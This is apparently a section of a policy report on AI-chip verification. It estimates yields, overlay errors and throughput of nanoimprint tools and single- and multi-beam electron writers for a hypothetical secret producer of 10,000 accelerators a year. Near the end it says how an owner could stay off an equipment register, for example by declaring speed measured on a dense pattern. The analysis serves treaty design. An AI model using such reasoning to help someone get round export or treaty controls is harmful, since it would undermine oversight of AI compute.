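The industry is moving towards smaller dies anyway. IEEE describes making the dense logic on an advanced process and putting the input and output circuits, which gain little from finer patterning, on cheaper dies. It also notes that high-NA EUV scanners print a field half the usual size, which makes large dies harder to produce. With 20 passes at 0.01 faults per square centimetre each, the Ascend 950's two 400 mm² dies would each yield 45%, more than double the figure for the H100-sized die.

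Spare circuits let a die survive some faults. Memory chips have long had them, which is one reason they tolerate so many more defects than logic chips. An accelerator consists largely of identical processing blocks, so its maker can switch off a faulty one and sell the chip with slightly less computing power. If such blocks make up 80% of an 814 mm² die and the chip is still useful with up to two disabled, the yield at 0.01 faults per square centimetre rises from 20% to about 62%. Counting partly disabled chips would probably also raise the 20% estimate for SMIC's 7-nanometre process.

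At 0.1 faults per square centimetre, spare blocks are much less useful. Even if the chip could lose twelve blocks, fewer than 2% of dies would work, because a fault in the fifth of the die that all the blocks share ruins the whole die.

Spares also give little protection against misalignment, because it tends to affect a circuit and its replacement together. *YAP+* (2025) models this for hybrid bonding, which joins dies by bringing matching copper pads into direct contact. If misalignment makes one pad fail, its duplicate is very likely to fail too.

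The last option is to use the non-optical tool for fewer layers. With two passes instead of 20, a tool that adds 0.1 faults per square centimetre would give the large die a yield of about 20%. But the owner would then have to print the other critical layers another way, probably by multiple patterning on deep-ultraviolet scanners, and an owner who can do that has less need of the non-optical tool.

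### Where the yield model goes wrong

Because real faults cluster, more dies escape them than the Poisson model predicts. A scratch or a burst of particles may put dozens of faults on one die and none on the next. A common correction replaces the Poisson formula with Y = (1 + A × D × L / α)^−α, where a smaller α means stronger clustering. With α = 2, the yield of the large die rises from 20% to 30% at 0.01 faults per square centimetre, and from almost nothing to 1.2% at 0.1.

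That last figure is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the bad patches fall on the same dies in every pass. If the patches in each pass are independent, the yield at 0.1 is only about one in a million. Clustering somewhat improves the yield of a dirty process, but a producer would be taking a risk by relying on it.

Repeating faults are a particular problem for nanoimprint. The maximum field is 26 by 33 mm (858 mm²), so an 814 mm² die takes up nearly all of it, and one fatal flaw in the template ruins every die that the template prints, whatever the average defect density. With four smaller dies in the field, the same flaw would ruin a quarter of them. Sreenivasan's cost model for memory allows about five repeating faults per square centimetre of template, which would put about 40 on each large die. An owner can inspect templates and reject the flawed ones, but a hard particle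 can damage a good template during use.

Some faults, such as a speck in an empty part of the circuit, may do no harm, and Sreenivasan counts only faults larger than half the smallest feature. If one fault in five were fatal, a tool could reach the same yield with five times the defect density allowed if every fault were fatal. Because of the size limit, a tool's defect density also depends on the pattern. A 9 nm fault counts on a pattern with 14 nm features, where the limit is 7 nm, but not on one with 20 nm features, where the limit is 10 nm. Two published defect densities are comparable only if both use the same size limit and an inspection machine that can detect faults that small.

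Running a nanoimprint tool faster also causes more defects, because the liquid has less time to fill the template and leaves gaps in the pattern. Sreenivasan argues that throughput figures mean little unless the toolmaker measures defects at the same speed. A tool may therefore be unable to make a working accelerator at its fastest setting.

### Whether a state could accept very low yields

A government that wants accelerators badly enough can tolerate yields that would bankrupt a company. The American Enterprise Institute cites an estimate that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent, and says Chinese chipmakers have been willing to absorb the expense. The next table shows how lower yields would affect a secret producer of 10,000 accelerators a year, assuming one 814 mm² die per accelerator, 20 passes per wafer and 6,100 productive hours.

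| Yield | Permitted faults/cm² per pass | Wafers per year | Required throughput (layer passes per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.004 | 333 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 0.010 | 833 | 2.7 |
| 2% | 0.024 | 8,333 | 27 |
| 0.1% | 0.042 | 167,000 | 546 |

A determined state could conceivably accept a yield of 2%, since the 8,333 wafers required are less than a week of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity. A yield of 0.1% would take almost four months of that capacity and the rated output of three high-NA scanners, which would be hard to keep secret. It would also require 500 times as many wafers as a 50% yield while tolerating only ten times as many defects. Smaller dies would provide the same defect tolerance with far fewer wafers.

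Discarding faulty dies works less well against misalignment than against random defects, because a misaligned layer can damage every die on the wafer, while random defects miss some. Suppose a tool has an overlay of 10 nm, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 3.3 nm in each direction. In the most favourable case, each error shifts a whole die by the same amount, so some dies will happen to be well aligned. About half would be within 3.5 nm in both directions after one pass, but only one in a million would be within 3.5 nm on all 20 passes. Making 10,000 accelerators of the 5-nanometre generation would then take more than 180 million wafers.

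A 7-nanometre design, with a tolerance of 5 nm, would do better. In this favourable case, about 0.3% of dies would meet that tolerance, or 3% with 12 passes. In practice, stretching and distortion within the field cause part of the error, so a large die would usually have some areas outside the tolerance even if its centre were well aligned.

The owner can also pattern a misaligned wafer again. Mack and Adel describe how factories measure overlay after patterning and rework the wafers if they expect too many failures. Rework reduces throughput, but a slow secret producer might have spare capacity. It works well when the whole wafer is off by a constant amount, which the next attempt can correct. It does not help much when the error varies randomly from field to field, since each new attempt misaligns a different set of dies.

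The remaining choice is a coarser design. By the quarter rule, a tool with 10 nm overlay can align wiring at a half-pitch of 40 nm, but a deep-ultraviolet scanner already prints 38 nm lines in one pass and does it much faster. For regular lines, a non-optical tool with an overlay worse than about 10 nm therefore adds little to what the owner of such a scanner can already make. The cut-off is nearer 14 nm for complicated patterns, for which Sreenivasan puts the scanner's limit at a pitch of about 110 nm. A producer without a scanner could still use the tool to make coarse chips, but would need many more wafers for the same computing power.

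## Single-beam electron writers

A single-beam electron writer can draw lines 8 nm wide, as fine as the best optical scanner can print, but it takes days or even years to pattern one 300 mm wafer. Electron beams have been used in lithography since the 1970s, and *Multi e-beam direct write* (de Boer, 2023) says that "resolution was never the limitation, but the throughput was". Making 10,000 accelerators a year would take more than 300 of these writers under generous assumptions and about 3,500 under more realistic ones. Their overlay is also too poor for the critical layers of a modern accelerator.

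### How long one pass takes

For an electron beam, the dose is the electric charge that each square centimetre of resist receives, measured in microcoulombs (µC), and the beam current is the charge that the beam delivers each second. The writing time follows directly:

**time = dose × area written ÷ beam current**

A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 cm². If the pattern covers half of it and the resist needs 30 µC/cm², the beam has to deliver about 10,600 µC. This takes 12 days at a current of 10 nanoamperes (nA) and 3 hours at 1 microampere (1,000 nA). Neither figure includes time for moving the wafer, finding alignment marks or recalibrating the beam.

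Ten nanoamperes is an ordinary beam current. Greibe (2015), in *E-beam Lithography @ DTU Danchip*, a lecture for users of a JEOL writer at a Danish university, lists settings from 0.2 to 60 nA. The *JBX-A9 Series Electron Beam Lithography System* page from JEOL USA, part of the Japanese equipment maker, gives a maximum of 400 nA for a model now on sale that accepts 300 mm wafers. One microampere (1,000 nA) is well above the highest current in either source.

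The dose of 30 µC/cm² is low for fine work. One resist in Greibe's lecture needs only 20 µC/cm², but the laboratory's standard resist needs about 300, and lines about 12 nm wide took 2,200. *Dispersive Microwave Sensing for Quantum Computing with Floating Electrons* (2026) used about 230 µC/cm² at 1 nA to balance resolution against speed. The table applies the formula to these settings, again with half the wafer written.

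| Setting | Current | Dose (µC/cm²) | Time per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical fast writer | 1,000 nA | 30 | 3 hours |
| JBX-A9 at its maximum current | 400 nA | 30 | 7 hours |
| Base case | 10 nA | 30 | 12 days |
| Example in Greibe's lecture | 2 nA | 300 | 1.7 years |
| Quantum-computing device | 1 nA | 230 | 2.6 years |
| 12 nm lines in Greibe's lecture | 0.2 nA | 2,200 | 123 years |

The slowest of these settings are impractical for a whole wafer, but laboratories use them for small devices, where the area to be written is tiny. A wire 1 mm long and 100 nm wide takes 0.15 seconds to write at 2 nA and 300 µC/cm².

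### Why the current cannot simply go up

Electrons repel one another, so adding more to a beam pushes them further off course. Stickel (1995), in *Coulomb interactions in particle-beam systems*, separates two effects. The average repulsion spreads the whole beam, which the operator can correct by adjusting the lenses. Chance encounters between individual electrons also blur the spot, and no lens can correct that. Stickel blames this blur for direct write's failure to become a viable manufacturing method.

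*Statistical Coulomb interactions in multi-beam SEM* (Stopka and Kruit, 2019) gives formulas for the random blur. In one common regime, the blur grows with the two-thirds power of the current, so raising the current from 10 nA to 1 µA makes it about 22 times larger. A higher voltage reduces the blur because faster electrons have less time to interact. In single-beam instruments, the repulsion degrades the beam most near the electron source, where it spreads the electrons' energies and makes the source effectively larger.

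The practical limit on beam current depends on feature size, because finer features need a narrower spot and therefore a smaller current. *MAPPER* (Slot, Wieland and colleagues, 2008) puts the typical maximum for one beam at 0.2 µA at 45 nm resolution. With that current and a dose of 30 µC/cm², a pass would take about 15 hours.

The basic formula leaves out a separate limit, scanning speed. The writer exposes a pattern as a grid of separate shots, and Greibe gives the required rate as f = I ÷ (Q × p²), where I is the current, Q the dose and p the distance between shots. At 10 nA and 30 µC/cm², with shots 5 nm apart, the writer would have to make 1.3 billion shots a second. The Danish machine can make 100 million and the JBX-A9 200 million. To avoid overexposing the resist, the operator would have to reduce the current to 0.75 nA on the Danish machine, where a pass would take 164 days instead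 of 12, or to 1.5 nA on the JBX-A9, where it would take 82 days.

A stronger beam does not help in that situation. At 30 µC/cm², the JBX-A9 can use its full 400 nA only if the shots are at least 82 nm apart, which is far too coarse for an accelerator's critical layers. An inspector who calculated throughput from the maximum current would get a pass time of 7 hours, which the machine could not achieve on those layers.

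### Why the dose cannot simply go down

A lower dose would shorten the pass, but electrons arrive at random, so a small feature might receive too few. This random variation, called shot noise, has a standard deviation of √N for a feature that receives N electrons on average, so the relative error grows as N shrinks. Slot and colleagues chose 4,000 electrons for each 45 nm square, or roughly 30 µC/cm², which is the dose in the base case. At that dose, three standard deviations are about 5% of the dose.

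The wiring of the H100's generation has a half-pitch of 14 nm. At 30 µC/cm², a 14 nm square receives only about 370 electrons, and three standard deviations are 16% of that number. Restoring the 4,000 electrons takes a dose of about 330 µC/cm², which lengthens the pass at 10 nA to 134 days. The beam stays on each shot longer at this dose, so the JBX-A9 could scan fast enough with shots 5 nm apart.

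An experiment supports the idea that each feature needs a fixed number of electrons. In *Shot noise models for sequential processes and the role of lateral mixing* (2006), Neureuther, Pease and colleagues wrote arrays of 391 small contact holes at increasing doses and counted how many opened. Half the holes opened when each received about 4,500 electrons, whatever the hole size, so smaller holes needed a higher dose per unit area.

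The results were also more erratic than expected from the number of electrons. The share of open holes rose so gradually with dose that each hole seemed to depend on only about 50 random events. Neureuther and colleagues suggest that effects at the resist's surface may be responsible. The holes' positions also varied by as much as 8 nm in both directions, more than twice the overlay error that the H100's generation can tolerate.

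An average of fifty events per feature is too few for a large chip. *Will stochastics be the ultimate limiter for nanopatterning?* gives an example in which a feature fails if it receives less than half the average number of events. Keeping failures to one in a billion then requires an average of 144 events per feature. By the same rule, an average of 50 would leave about one feature in 5,000 unprinted, or millions on an accelerator die.

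More sensitive resists need fewer electrons, but they also reduce resolution. In the usual kind, each electron sets off a chain of chemical changes that spreads beyond where the electron landed. *Advanced scanning probe lithography* (2015) attributes poorer resolution to both higher currents and more sensitive resists.

### Tennant's law

These limits together produce a steep trade-off between resolution and speed. In the mid-1990s Donald Tennant compared a wide range of patterning methods and found that the area a tool patterns each second is roughly proportional to the fifth power of its resolution:

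**area per second = k × R⁵**

R is the smallest feature in nanometres, and k was about 4.3 in 1995, with area measured in square nanometres. Halving the feature size makes the tool 32 times slower.

*Will stochastics be the ultimate limiter for nanopatterning?* derives the fifth power from shot noise. If features are half as wide, four times as many fit in the same area. The resist also has to be half as thick, so each electron causes half as many chemical changes and each feature needs twice as many electrons. A beam of half the width and the same intensity carries a quarter of the current. Writing the same area therefore takes 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 times as long, which is two to the fifth power.

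The estimate of 134 days includes only the first of these factors, because it keeps the current at 10 nA and ignores resist thickness. Under the full law, shrinking the features in the base case from 45 nm to 14 nm raises the writing time from 12 days to more than 11 years. With the 1995 value of k, a whole wafer at 14 nm would take about 970 years. Better sources and resists have raised k since then, so the law is more useful for comparing feature sizes than for predicting the speed of a particular machine.

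Optical scanners avoided this trade-off for decades because a mask lets them print about 100 billion picture elements at once, and their light sources were bright enough that shot noise hardly mattered. Semiconductor Engineering's *Tennant's Law Part 2* argues that EUV scanners are now subject to it because they have less light, although they still print a large area at a time.

An electron-beam writer produces its finest line and reaches its highest speed in different operating modes, so a treaty that limited throughput would have to specify the feature size at which inspectors measure throughput.

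### Placement errors in real machines

In March 2016 JEOL tested a newly installed JBX-6300FS writer at the University of Waterloo in Canada. JEOL's *Site Acceptance Test Results* (2016) records a line 8.0 nm wide, which just met the specification of 8 nm or less. The overlay specification was looser, at ±20 nm, but every placement error listed is below 10 nm.

University of Waterloo's *General Info* page for the machine lists the ±20 nm for a high-speed mode and a limit of ±9 nm for a high-resolution mode, which explains part of the difference. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Electron Beam Direct Write Lithography System (EBL)* page gives ±12 nm for a writer of another make, the EBPG 5200, and University of Leeds' *Electron Beam Lithography System* page gives "below 25 nm" for its own JBX-6300FS. The newer JBX-A9 has a specification of ±9 nm.

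Even ±9 nm is more than twice the 3.5 nm that the H100's generation needs. JEOL's test at Waterloo also compared two layers both written by electron beam. A secret producer using mix-and-match would have to align the writer's layers with those from an optical scanner, which would probably be harder.

Careful users can improve on the specification. In Greibe's tests, the overlay error was 5 ± 3 nm in one direction and 3 ± 2 nm in the other. If the ± values are one standard deviation, the mean plus three standard deviations is 14 nm and 9 nm, respectively.

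Single-beam writers also have to stitch a pattern together from small squares, a problem that optical scanners largely avoid. An electron beam loses accuracy if it is bent too far, so the machine writes one square, moves the wafer and writes the next square beside it. The Waterloo machine's squares are 0.5 mm wide in high-speed mode and 62.5 µm wide in high-resolution mode. An 814 mm² die would need about 3,300 of the larger squares or 208,000 of the smaller ones, and the parts of every wire that crosses a boundary have to line up. Greibe measured stitching errors averaging 6 nm in one direction and 13 nm in the other. If a 14 nm wire were shifted sideways by 13 nm at a boundary, its two parts would overlap by only 1 nm.

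Moving between the smaller squares also takes time. If each move took a tenth of a second, the moves would add two weeks to a pass over 60 dies.

Temperature changes make long passes even harder. Greibe's laboratory limits drift to 0.05°C an hour, but a 0.05°C rise expands a 300 mm silicon wafer by about 38 nm. Limiting the expansion to 3.5 nm requires keeping the temperature within about 0.005°C, the figure Sreenivasan gives for EUV scanners. A writer can remove some of the error by realigning to marks beside each chip, but it would have to keep doing so for days or months.

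### China's Xizhi writer

In August 2025 Zhejiang University announced Xizhi. *China unveils first homegrown electron beam lithography machine* (Hangzhou government, 2025) describes it as the country's first commercial electron-beam writer. The machine runs at 100 kilovolts, draws lines 8 nm wide and has a stated accuracy of 0.6 nm. Its developers intend it for quantum chips and for the early stages of chip development, when designs change often. *EBL system marks leap in quantum technology* (Chen, 2025) reports that Huawei's chip-design arm, HiSilicon, and several research institutes were discussing purchases.

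Neither article explains what the 0.6 nm refers to. It more likely describes how finely Xizhi can position its beam or stage than its overlay, because an overlay of 0.6 nm would be better than the 0.7 nm that ASML's high-NA scanner achieves. The JBX-A9 positions its stage in steps of 0.15 nm but has an overlay of only ±9 nm.

Neither article gives a writing speed, a beam current or a dose, so a register based on declared throughput could not classify Xizhi from public information. Assuming 4,000 electrons in each 8 nm square and a current of 10 nA, one pass over half a wafer would take more than a year. Xizhi would have to differ greatly from other single-beam writers to matter for volume production.

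### How many writers a secret producer would need

Each writer's annual output, in passes, is the 6,100 productive hours assumed earlier divided by the time per pass. The next table assumes that each wafer needs 20 passes and yields 30 working accelerators.

| Time per pass | Passes per writer per year | Accelerators per writer per year | Writers for 10,000 accelerators a year |
|---|---|---|---|
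| 3 hours | 2,070 | 3,100 | 4 |
| 12 days | 21 | 31 | 322 |
| 134 days | 1.9 | 3 | 3,500 |

The first row shows why beam current matters so much to a treaty. Four writers that could deliver 1 µA in a fine spot, and scan fast enough to use it, would supply 10,000 accelerators a year. No single-beam machine described here comes close to that performance.

A fleet of 322 would be hard to assemble secretly. Each JBX-A9 occupies about 39 m², so the machines alone would fill about 12,600 m². They also need quiet surroundings. The site guidance in Greibe's lecture warns against a motorway within 50 metres or a lift within 15. Electricity use would be a weaker clue for inspectors, since each machine draws about 5 kilowatts and the whole fleet about 1.6 megawatts.

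At 12 days a pass, a single writer would take about a year to finish one 20-pass wafer. That output is in theory enough to exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

In practice the wafer would probably yield nothing useful. The pass time of twelve days is for 45 nm features, and at 134 days a pass the same wafer would take more than ten years. A tool with 10 nm overlay, close to the best specification here, would align only about one die in a million on all 20 passes. Stitching errors and unprinted features would ruin most of the dies that did align. Overlay is the least certain of these obstacles, because a skilled laboratory can achieve better overlay than the specification, but that would not make the writing faster.

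The owner could instead make a coarser chip. An overlay of ±9 nm is good enough for the 28-nanometre generation, whose half-pitch is 45 nm, and 12 days is then a fair estimate for each pass. But only about a tenth as many transistors would fit in the same area. If computing power were proportional to density, 30 working dies would provide about 3 H100-equivalents, and a wafer on which all 60 dies worked would provide about 6.

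## Multi-beam electron writers from Mapper and Multibeam

Running many electron beams side by side cuts the time for one pass from days to about an hour. That is close to the threshold of 55 minutes, at which a single tool could supply 10,000 accelerators a year. The Dutch company Mapper, which went bankrupt in 2018, measured half a wafer an hour on a machine built for 65,000 beams. The American company Multibeam now offers a machine that it rates at one to two wafers an hour. Both machines have overlay errors of roughly 9 to 25 nm, which is too much for a modern accelerator. The H100's generation needs about 3.5 nm. The speed of Multibeam's machine depends on how much of the wafer the pattern covers, and it can be ten times faster on one layer than on another.

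### How Mapper split one beam into 65,000

Mapper's first product, the FLX-1200, splits the broad beam from a single electron source into 65,000 narrow ones, each with its own tiny lenses. The beams never converge on a common point, which largely avoids the repulsion between electrons that limits the current in a single-beam writer.

A data system converts the layer's pattern into a bitmap, a grid of on and off points, and sends it as light signals over optical links of the kind used in telecommunications. The signals control a chip called the blanker, which has a hole for every beam and switches each beam on or off. Almut Stegemann of Mapper said in a workshop presentation that TSMC made the blanker on its 65-nanometre process.

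*Performance validation of Mapper's FLX-1200* (Wieland, Pradelles and colleagues, 2019) compares the writing motion to an inkjet printer's. The wafer moves under a slit filled with beams while the beams sweep sideways together over 2 micrometres. Each beam makes a spot about 25 nm across. The machine writes one column of fields in a single scan, then returns to the start and moves to the next column.

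Splitting the beam allows a large total current. Mapper planned a later version with ten times as many beams, 650,000 in all, that would deliver 170 microamperes to the wafer. That is 17,000 times the 10 nA in the base case for a single-beam writer, but each beam would have carried about 0.26 nA.

Mapper also ran its beams at 5 kilovolts, compared with 100 in China's Xizhi writer. Slower electrons expose the resist more efficiently and heat the wafer less. Mapper's engineers calculated that heating would be 30 times worse at 100 kilovolts.

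### What the FLX-1200 achieved

Mapper installed the machine at CEA-Leti, a research institute in Grenoble. The company was aiming for one wafer an hour at the 28-nanometre generation, and expected the same electron source to support ten an hour after upgrades to the optics. It measured half a wafer an hour, including loading and other overheads. By August 2017 all 65,000 switches were working, and Mapper quoted 85 minutes a wafer, or 0.7 an hour. Stegemann reported an output of more than 450 wafers a month, which is about 0.6 an hour if the machine runs around the clock.

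Mapper and CEA-Leti published several accuracy tests, under quite different conditions.

| Test | Conditions | Stitching error | Overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early double exposure | Wafer stayed in the machine; 480 points within 100 × 100 mm | not given | 7 nm and 5 nm in the two directions |
| Full set of beams, 2017 | Lines at 42 nm half-pitch | 12 nm | 15 nm, with extra calibration and matching |
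| Standard exposure of the prototype | Lines at 60 nm half-pitch; 100 fields of 5 × 5 mm in under an hour | 15 nm | 25 nm |

The hundred fields in the last test cover only 25 cm², or 3.5% of a 300 mm wafer. The FLX-1200 scans at the same speed whether its beams are on or off, so the test may have taken almost as long as writing a full wafer. The test does not prove that the machine could write a full wafer in an hour.

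By the quarter rule, an overlay of 15 nm is enough for a half-pitch of 60 nm, and 25 nm is enough for a half-pitch of 100 nm. Mapper's target, the 28 nm generation, needs about 11 nm. Only the early test met that figure, and it left out the error from removing and realigning a wafer, which a factory must do for every layer.

Wieland and colleagues also photographed 60 nm wide lines from 824 groups of beams and found that the width varied by 8 nm at three standard deviations, which is more than half the width of a 14 nm wire.

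The FLX-1200 would have mattered to a treaty on speed alone. At half a wafer an hour, one machine completes about 3,000 passes in a year of 6,100 productive hours. If each wafer needs 20 critical passes and yields 30 working dies, that is enough for about 4,600 accelerators a year, and three machines would exceed 10,000. Yet a registration threshold of one pass an hour would have covered the machine at its advertised speed but not at its measured speed.

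### The bankruptcy and an apparent revival

Mapper went bankrupt on 28 December 2018. A month later, ASML agreed to buy Mapper's intellectual property and said it intended to offer jobs to the research and assembly staff and move the researchers to ASML projects (ASML 2019). ASML had little interest in the writer as a product. According to Van Gerven's *Pentagon pushed for ASML's acquisition of Mapper*, ASML had concluded around 2000 that electron beams would never be fast enough for chip production. Before its bankruptcy, Mapper had turned to making chips that each carry a unique pattern, mainly for security. ASML's chief executive thought this market would need at most one tool a year.

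Governments pushed for the purchase. According to van Gerven, who summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC Handelsblad, the US military first tried to rescue Mapper through a contractor. When that failed, the Pentagon urged the Dutch government to step in, partly because Mapper had earlier approached potential Chinese investors. The Dutch government turned to ASML, which outbid its competitors. Two governments therefore thought a machine that wrote less than one wafer an hour was worth controlling, although the Pentagon was probably interested in secure military chips rather than volume production.

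According to a post on Habr, a Russian technology site, some of the other bidders wanted to continue developing the writer. Mapper had also owned a plant in Moscow that made microscopic mechanical devices. It sold the plant to the Russian company Rusnano in the second half of 2018. The plant stayed in business, so ASML's purchase may not have brought all of Mapper's know-how under one owner.

SecureFoundry, a defence supplier in Texas, appears to have revived Mapper's design. It announced a writer with 65,000 parallel beams and an architecture "originally pioneered in Europe" (SecureFoundry, 2025). *Rapid Nanofabrication with Maskless Multi-Electron Beam Direct Write System* (Emanuel, Choi and colleagues) describes a multi-beam writer developed by SecureFoundry and the University of Connecticut, and its only reference is a paper on Mapper's technology. Dallas Innovates, a business news site,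 lists a SecureFoundry location in Eindhoven, a few kilometres from ASML's headquarters. None of these sources explains how SecureFoundry obtained the design or whether ASML licensed it.

SecureFoundry reports patterning a 100 mm wafer in 15 minutes. A 300 mm wafer has nine times the area, so at the same rate it would take two and a quarter hours. That is a throughput of about 0.44 wafers an hour, close to Mapper's measured speed. The company recommends the machine for the 22- to 65-nanometre generations and gives no overlay figure.

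SecureFoundry runs the writer only in secure American facilities, where it makes chips for customers. A register based on equipment sales and transfers might never record such a machine, because its owner sells the chips rather than the machine itself.

### Multibeam's MBX

Mapper split one electron source into thousands of beams, whereas Multibeam gives each beam its own miniature column. Multibeam's MBX, introduced in July 2026, has about 18 columns, according to LaPedus. Each column calibrates and aligns itself and writes independently while the wafer moves. Multibeam designed the machine for advanced packaging, photonics (circuits that carry light), quantum devices and similar work, not leading-edge logic.

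Multibeam's *Our Products* page lists a typical throughput of one to two wafers an hour for each writing chamber. Overlay error is typically below 30% of the line width, and the smallest features are 30 nm for isolated lines and 50 nm for dense patterns. The overlay limit is therefore 9 nm for the finest isolated lines and 15 nm for the finest dense patterns. The page gives the maximum number of chambers as three in one place and two in another. Three chambers would complete three to six wafer passes an hour.

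The MBX cannot print an accelerator's critical layers, because its finest dense patterns are coarser than the 38 nm lines that a deep-ultraviolet scanner prints in one pass. Its overlay error is also at least two and a half times too large. If it could print those layers, a machine with three chambers could supply about 27,000 to 55,000 accelerators a year. A register based only on throughput would therefore include the MBX, even though it would be of little help to a secret producer that already owned a scanner.

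Published measurements support the resolution figure better than those for overlay and throughput. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Use of E-Beam Lithography to Optimize Lithography Patterning on SiC Wafers*, used Multibeam's technology to write 200 nm lines across a wafer whose surface varied in height by 45 micrometres. The lines measured between 195 and 201 nm wide. The paper also shows 30 nm lines and 36 nm vias, but reports neither overlay nor wafers per hour. It appeared before the MBX, so the overlay and speed figures for the new machine come from Multibeam's own specification.

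Sources can disagree even about resolution. LaPedus gives 80 nm for Multibeam's previous machine. Multibeam said in a Business Wire release announcing the first delivery, to the American chipmaker SkyWater, that the same platform could produce features below 50 nm. If a treaty set its limit at 60 nm, whether the machine had to be registered would depend on which figure was used.

Multibeam (2026) announced that National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan had ordered an MBX, for delivery in 2027, to write the dense wiring that connects chips inside a package. AI accelerators need such wiring, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers packaging equipment, so the MBX could fall under its definition even if nobody used it to pattern transistors.

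### Using electrons only to cut lines

Multibeam's earlier plans were aimed at advanced logic. They relied on complementary lithography, a form of mix-and-match that Yan Borodovsky of Intel proposed in 2010. Optical scanners print regular lines quickly, and electron beams are good at small, scattered marks, so each does the part that suits it. Liu, Tran and colleagues, in *Multiple Columns for High Throughput Complementary E-Beam Lithography (CEBL)*, published in 2012, describe the process:

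1. Designers restrict each wiring layer to parallel lines that run in one direction.
2. A deep-ultraviolet scanner prints lines and spaces 40 nm wide, near its limit.
3. The factory coats the sides of these lines with a film and etches away the rest, which leaves twice as many lines, each 20 nm wide.
4. A separate pass cuts the lines wherever the circuit needs a gap.

The cuts are the hard part for a scanner to print because they are small and irregularly placed. At this scale, a deep-ultraviolet machine needs four passes with four masks, while an EUV machine needs one pass. An electron-beam writer could make the cuts in one pass with no mask.

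Liu and colleagues proposed a machine with 88 columns, each writing an area of about 30 by 30 mm. In one logic circuit they examined, the cuts took up only about 3% of the area, so a beam that jumps directly from cut to cut saves most of the writing time. With 25 nA in each column, a resist that needs 30 µC/cm² and cuts covering 5% of the wafer, writing a wafer takes 7.8 minutes. Allowing for loading, alignment and beam settling, they projected close to five wafers an hour.

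Their more detailed estimates vary with the size of the cut, from 7.7 wafers an hour at 45 nm to 4.9 at 32 nm and 2.5 at 16 nm. This is a threefold fall between 45 and 16 nm, whereas Tennant's law would predict a fall of more than 170-fold. Liu and colleagues assume that raising the voltage for finer cuts lets each column focus more current into a smaller spot, and they support this with simulated spot sizes.

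They also accept more random variation than Mapper did. At 16 nm their dose puts about 1,600 electrons into each square. Raising that to the 4,000 that Slot and colleagues chose would slow the machine to about 1.3 wafers an hour. Even then, one machine would slightly exceed the 1.1 passes an hour needed for 10,000 accelerators a year, assuming 20 critical layers that each need a single cutting pass.

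The MBX has about a fifth as many columns as the 2012 proposal. Eighteen columns with the same current and dose would complete about 0.55 passes an hour on 16 nm cuts, so an owner would need two such machines to make 10,000 accelerators a year. The machines would have to print finer features than the MBX, whose smallest feature is 30 nm.

Overlay would still be an obstacle, because cutting lines reduces the area a writer has to expose but does not relax the alignment requirement. In the example from Mack and Adel, a cut through wiring at a 28 nm pitch has 7 nm to spare on each side. If the MBX's best figure of 9 nm is three standard deviations, about one cut in fifty would miss by more than 7 nm, or well over a hundred million cuts on a large die.

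A machine that aligned well enough would be most useful to an owner who already had deep-ultraviolet scanners. Each electron pass would replace four optical ones, and the owner would not have to order masks for the cuts. Stegemann also listed cutting for advanced logic among the uses of Mapper's future machines, which were to have more than a million beams.

### How the pattern changes the speed

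The throughput of a writer that skips blank areas depends on the pattern. The next table uses writing times from Liu and colleagues for the 88-column design at 30 µC/cm² and adds two minutes per wafer for loading and alignment. It leaves out the time for beams to settle, so actual throughput would be lower.

| Share of wafer written | Writing time | Layer passes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 3.9 minutes | 10 |
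| 5% | 7.8 minutes | 6.1 |
| 10% | 15.6 minutes | 3.4 |
| 20% | 31.3 minutes | 1.8 |
| 40% | 62.6 minutes | 0.9 |

The speed varies elevenfold with the same machine, beam current and resist. Denser patterns would not lower it much further, because when a pattern covers more than half the wafer, the operator can usually switch to a resist that responds in the opposite way and write the gaps instead.

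Multibeam publishes an even wider throughput range for the MBX. One chamber typically completes one to two wafers an hour but reaches 25 when it writes security identifiers, which occupy a tiny part of each chip. Under a treaty threshold of ten passes an hour, the machine would have to be registered if its throughput were measured on the identifier pattern, but not if it were measured on a typical one.

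The typical figure may be for a fairly sparse pattern. If each of the 18 columns delivers 15 nA and the resist needs 20 µC/cm², the values that Liu and colleagues used for a 5-kilovolt column, the machine could write about 7% of a wafer in an hour. A pattern covering half the wafer would take more than seven hours. Multibeam may have raised the current since 2012, which would make dense patterns faster to write. Its published comparisons vary too widely to resolve this, with gains over conventional electron-beam writers ranging from 10 to 1,000 times.

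Mapper's machine instead sweeps its beams over the entire field and switches them off above blank areas, so a sparse layer takes as long as a dense one. Stegemann presented this as an advantage over traditional writers. At 40% coverage, the 88-column design would be slightly slower than Mapper's target of one wafer an hour, but at 2.5% it would be ten times as fast.

An owner who wanted to stay off a register could truthfully declare a speed measured on a dense pattern, then use the machine for cuts, which it writes fast enough to warrant registration. A limit in wafers per hour therefore needs to specify a reference pattern as well as a dose.

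### Demonstrated and projected speeds

In 2017 Sreenivasan, who was affiliated with Canon's nanoimprint subsidiary and the University of Texas, estimated that multi-beam writers would have to become at least 30,000 times faster to pattern wafers in production. He started from the machines that write masks and templates, which take five to six hours to write one field of 26 by 33 mm. At that speed, a wafer of about 100 fields would take 500 to 600 hours, compared with a target of about one minute.

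The commercial target is a minute a wafer, but a secret producer of 10,000 accelerators a year could take 55 minutes. Mask writers would have to be about 550 to 650 times as fast to meet that slower pace. The FLX-1200, at two hours a wafer, was 250 to 300 times as fast as the mask writers, though it wrote far wider lines than those of a leading-edge template. Sreenivasan expected multi-beam writers to suit only small volumes of custom chips, even if engineers solved the technical problems, but a secret producer may need only small volumes.

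The next table separates speeds that someone measured from those that a designer or maker expects.

| Design | Measured (layer passes per hour) | Specified or projected |
|---|---|---|
| Mask writer used on a wafer | 0.002, calculated from one field | none |
| Mapper FLX-1200 | 0.5 | 1, rising to 10 |
| Mapper's planned clusters | none | over 40 |
| SecureFoundry's 65,000-beam writer | 0.44, scaled up from a 100 mm wafer | none |
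| Multibeam's 88-column proposal | none | 2.5 to 7.7, for cuts |
| Multibeam MBX | none | 1 to 2 per chamber, 25 for identifiers |

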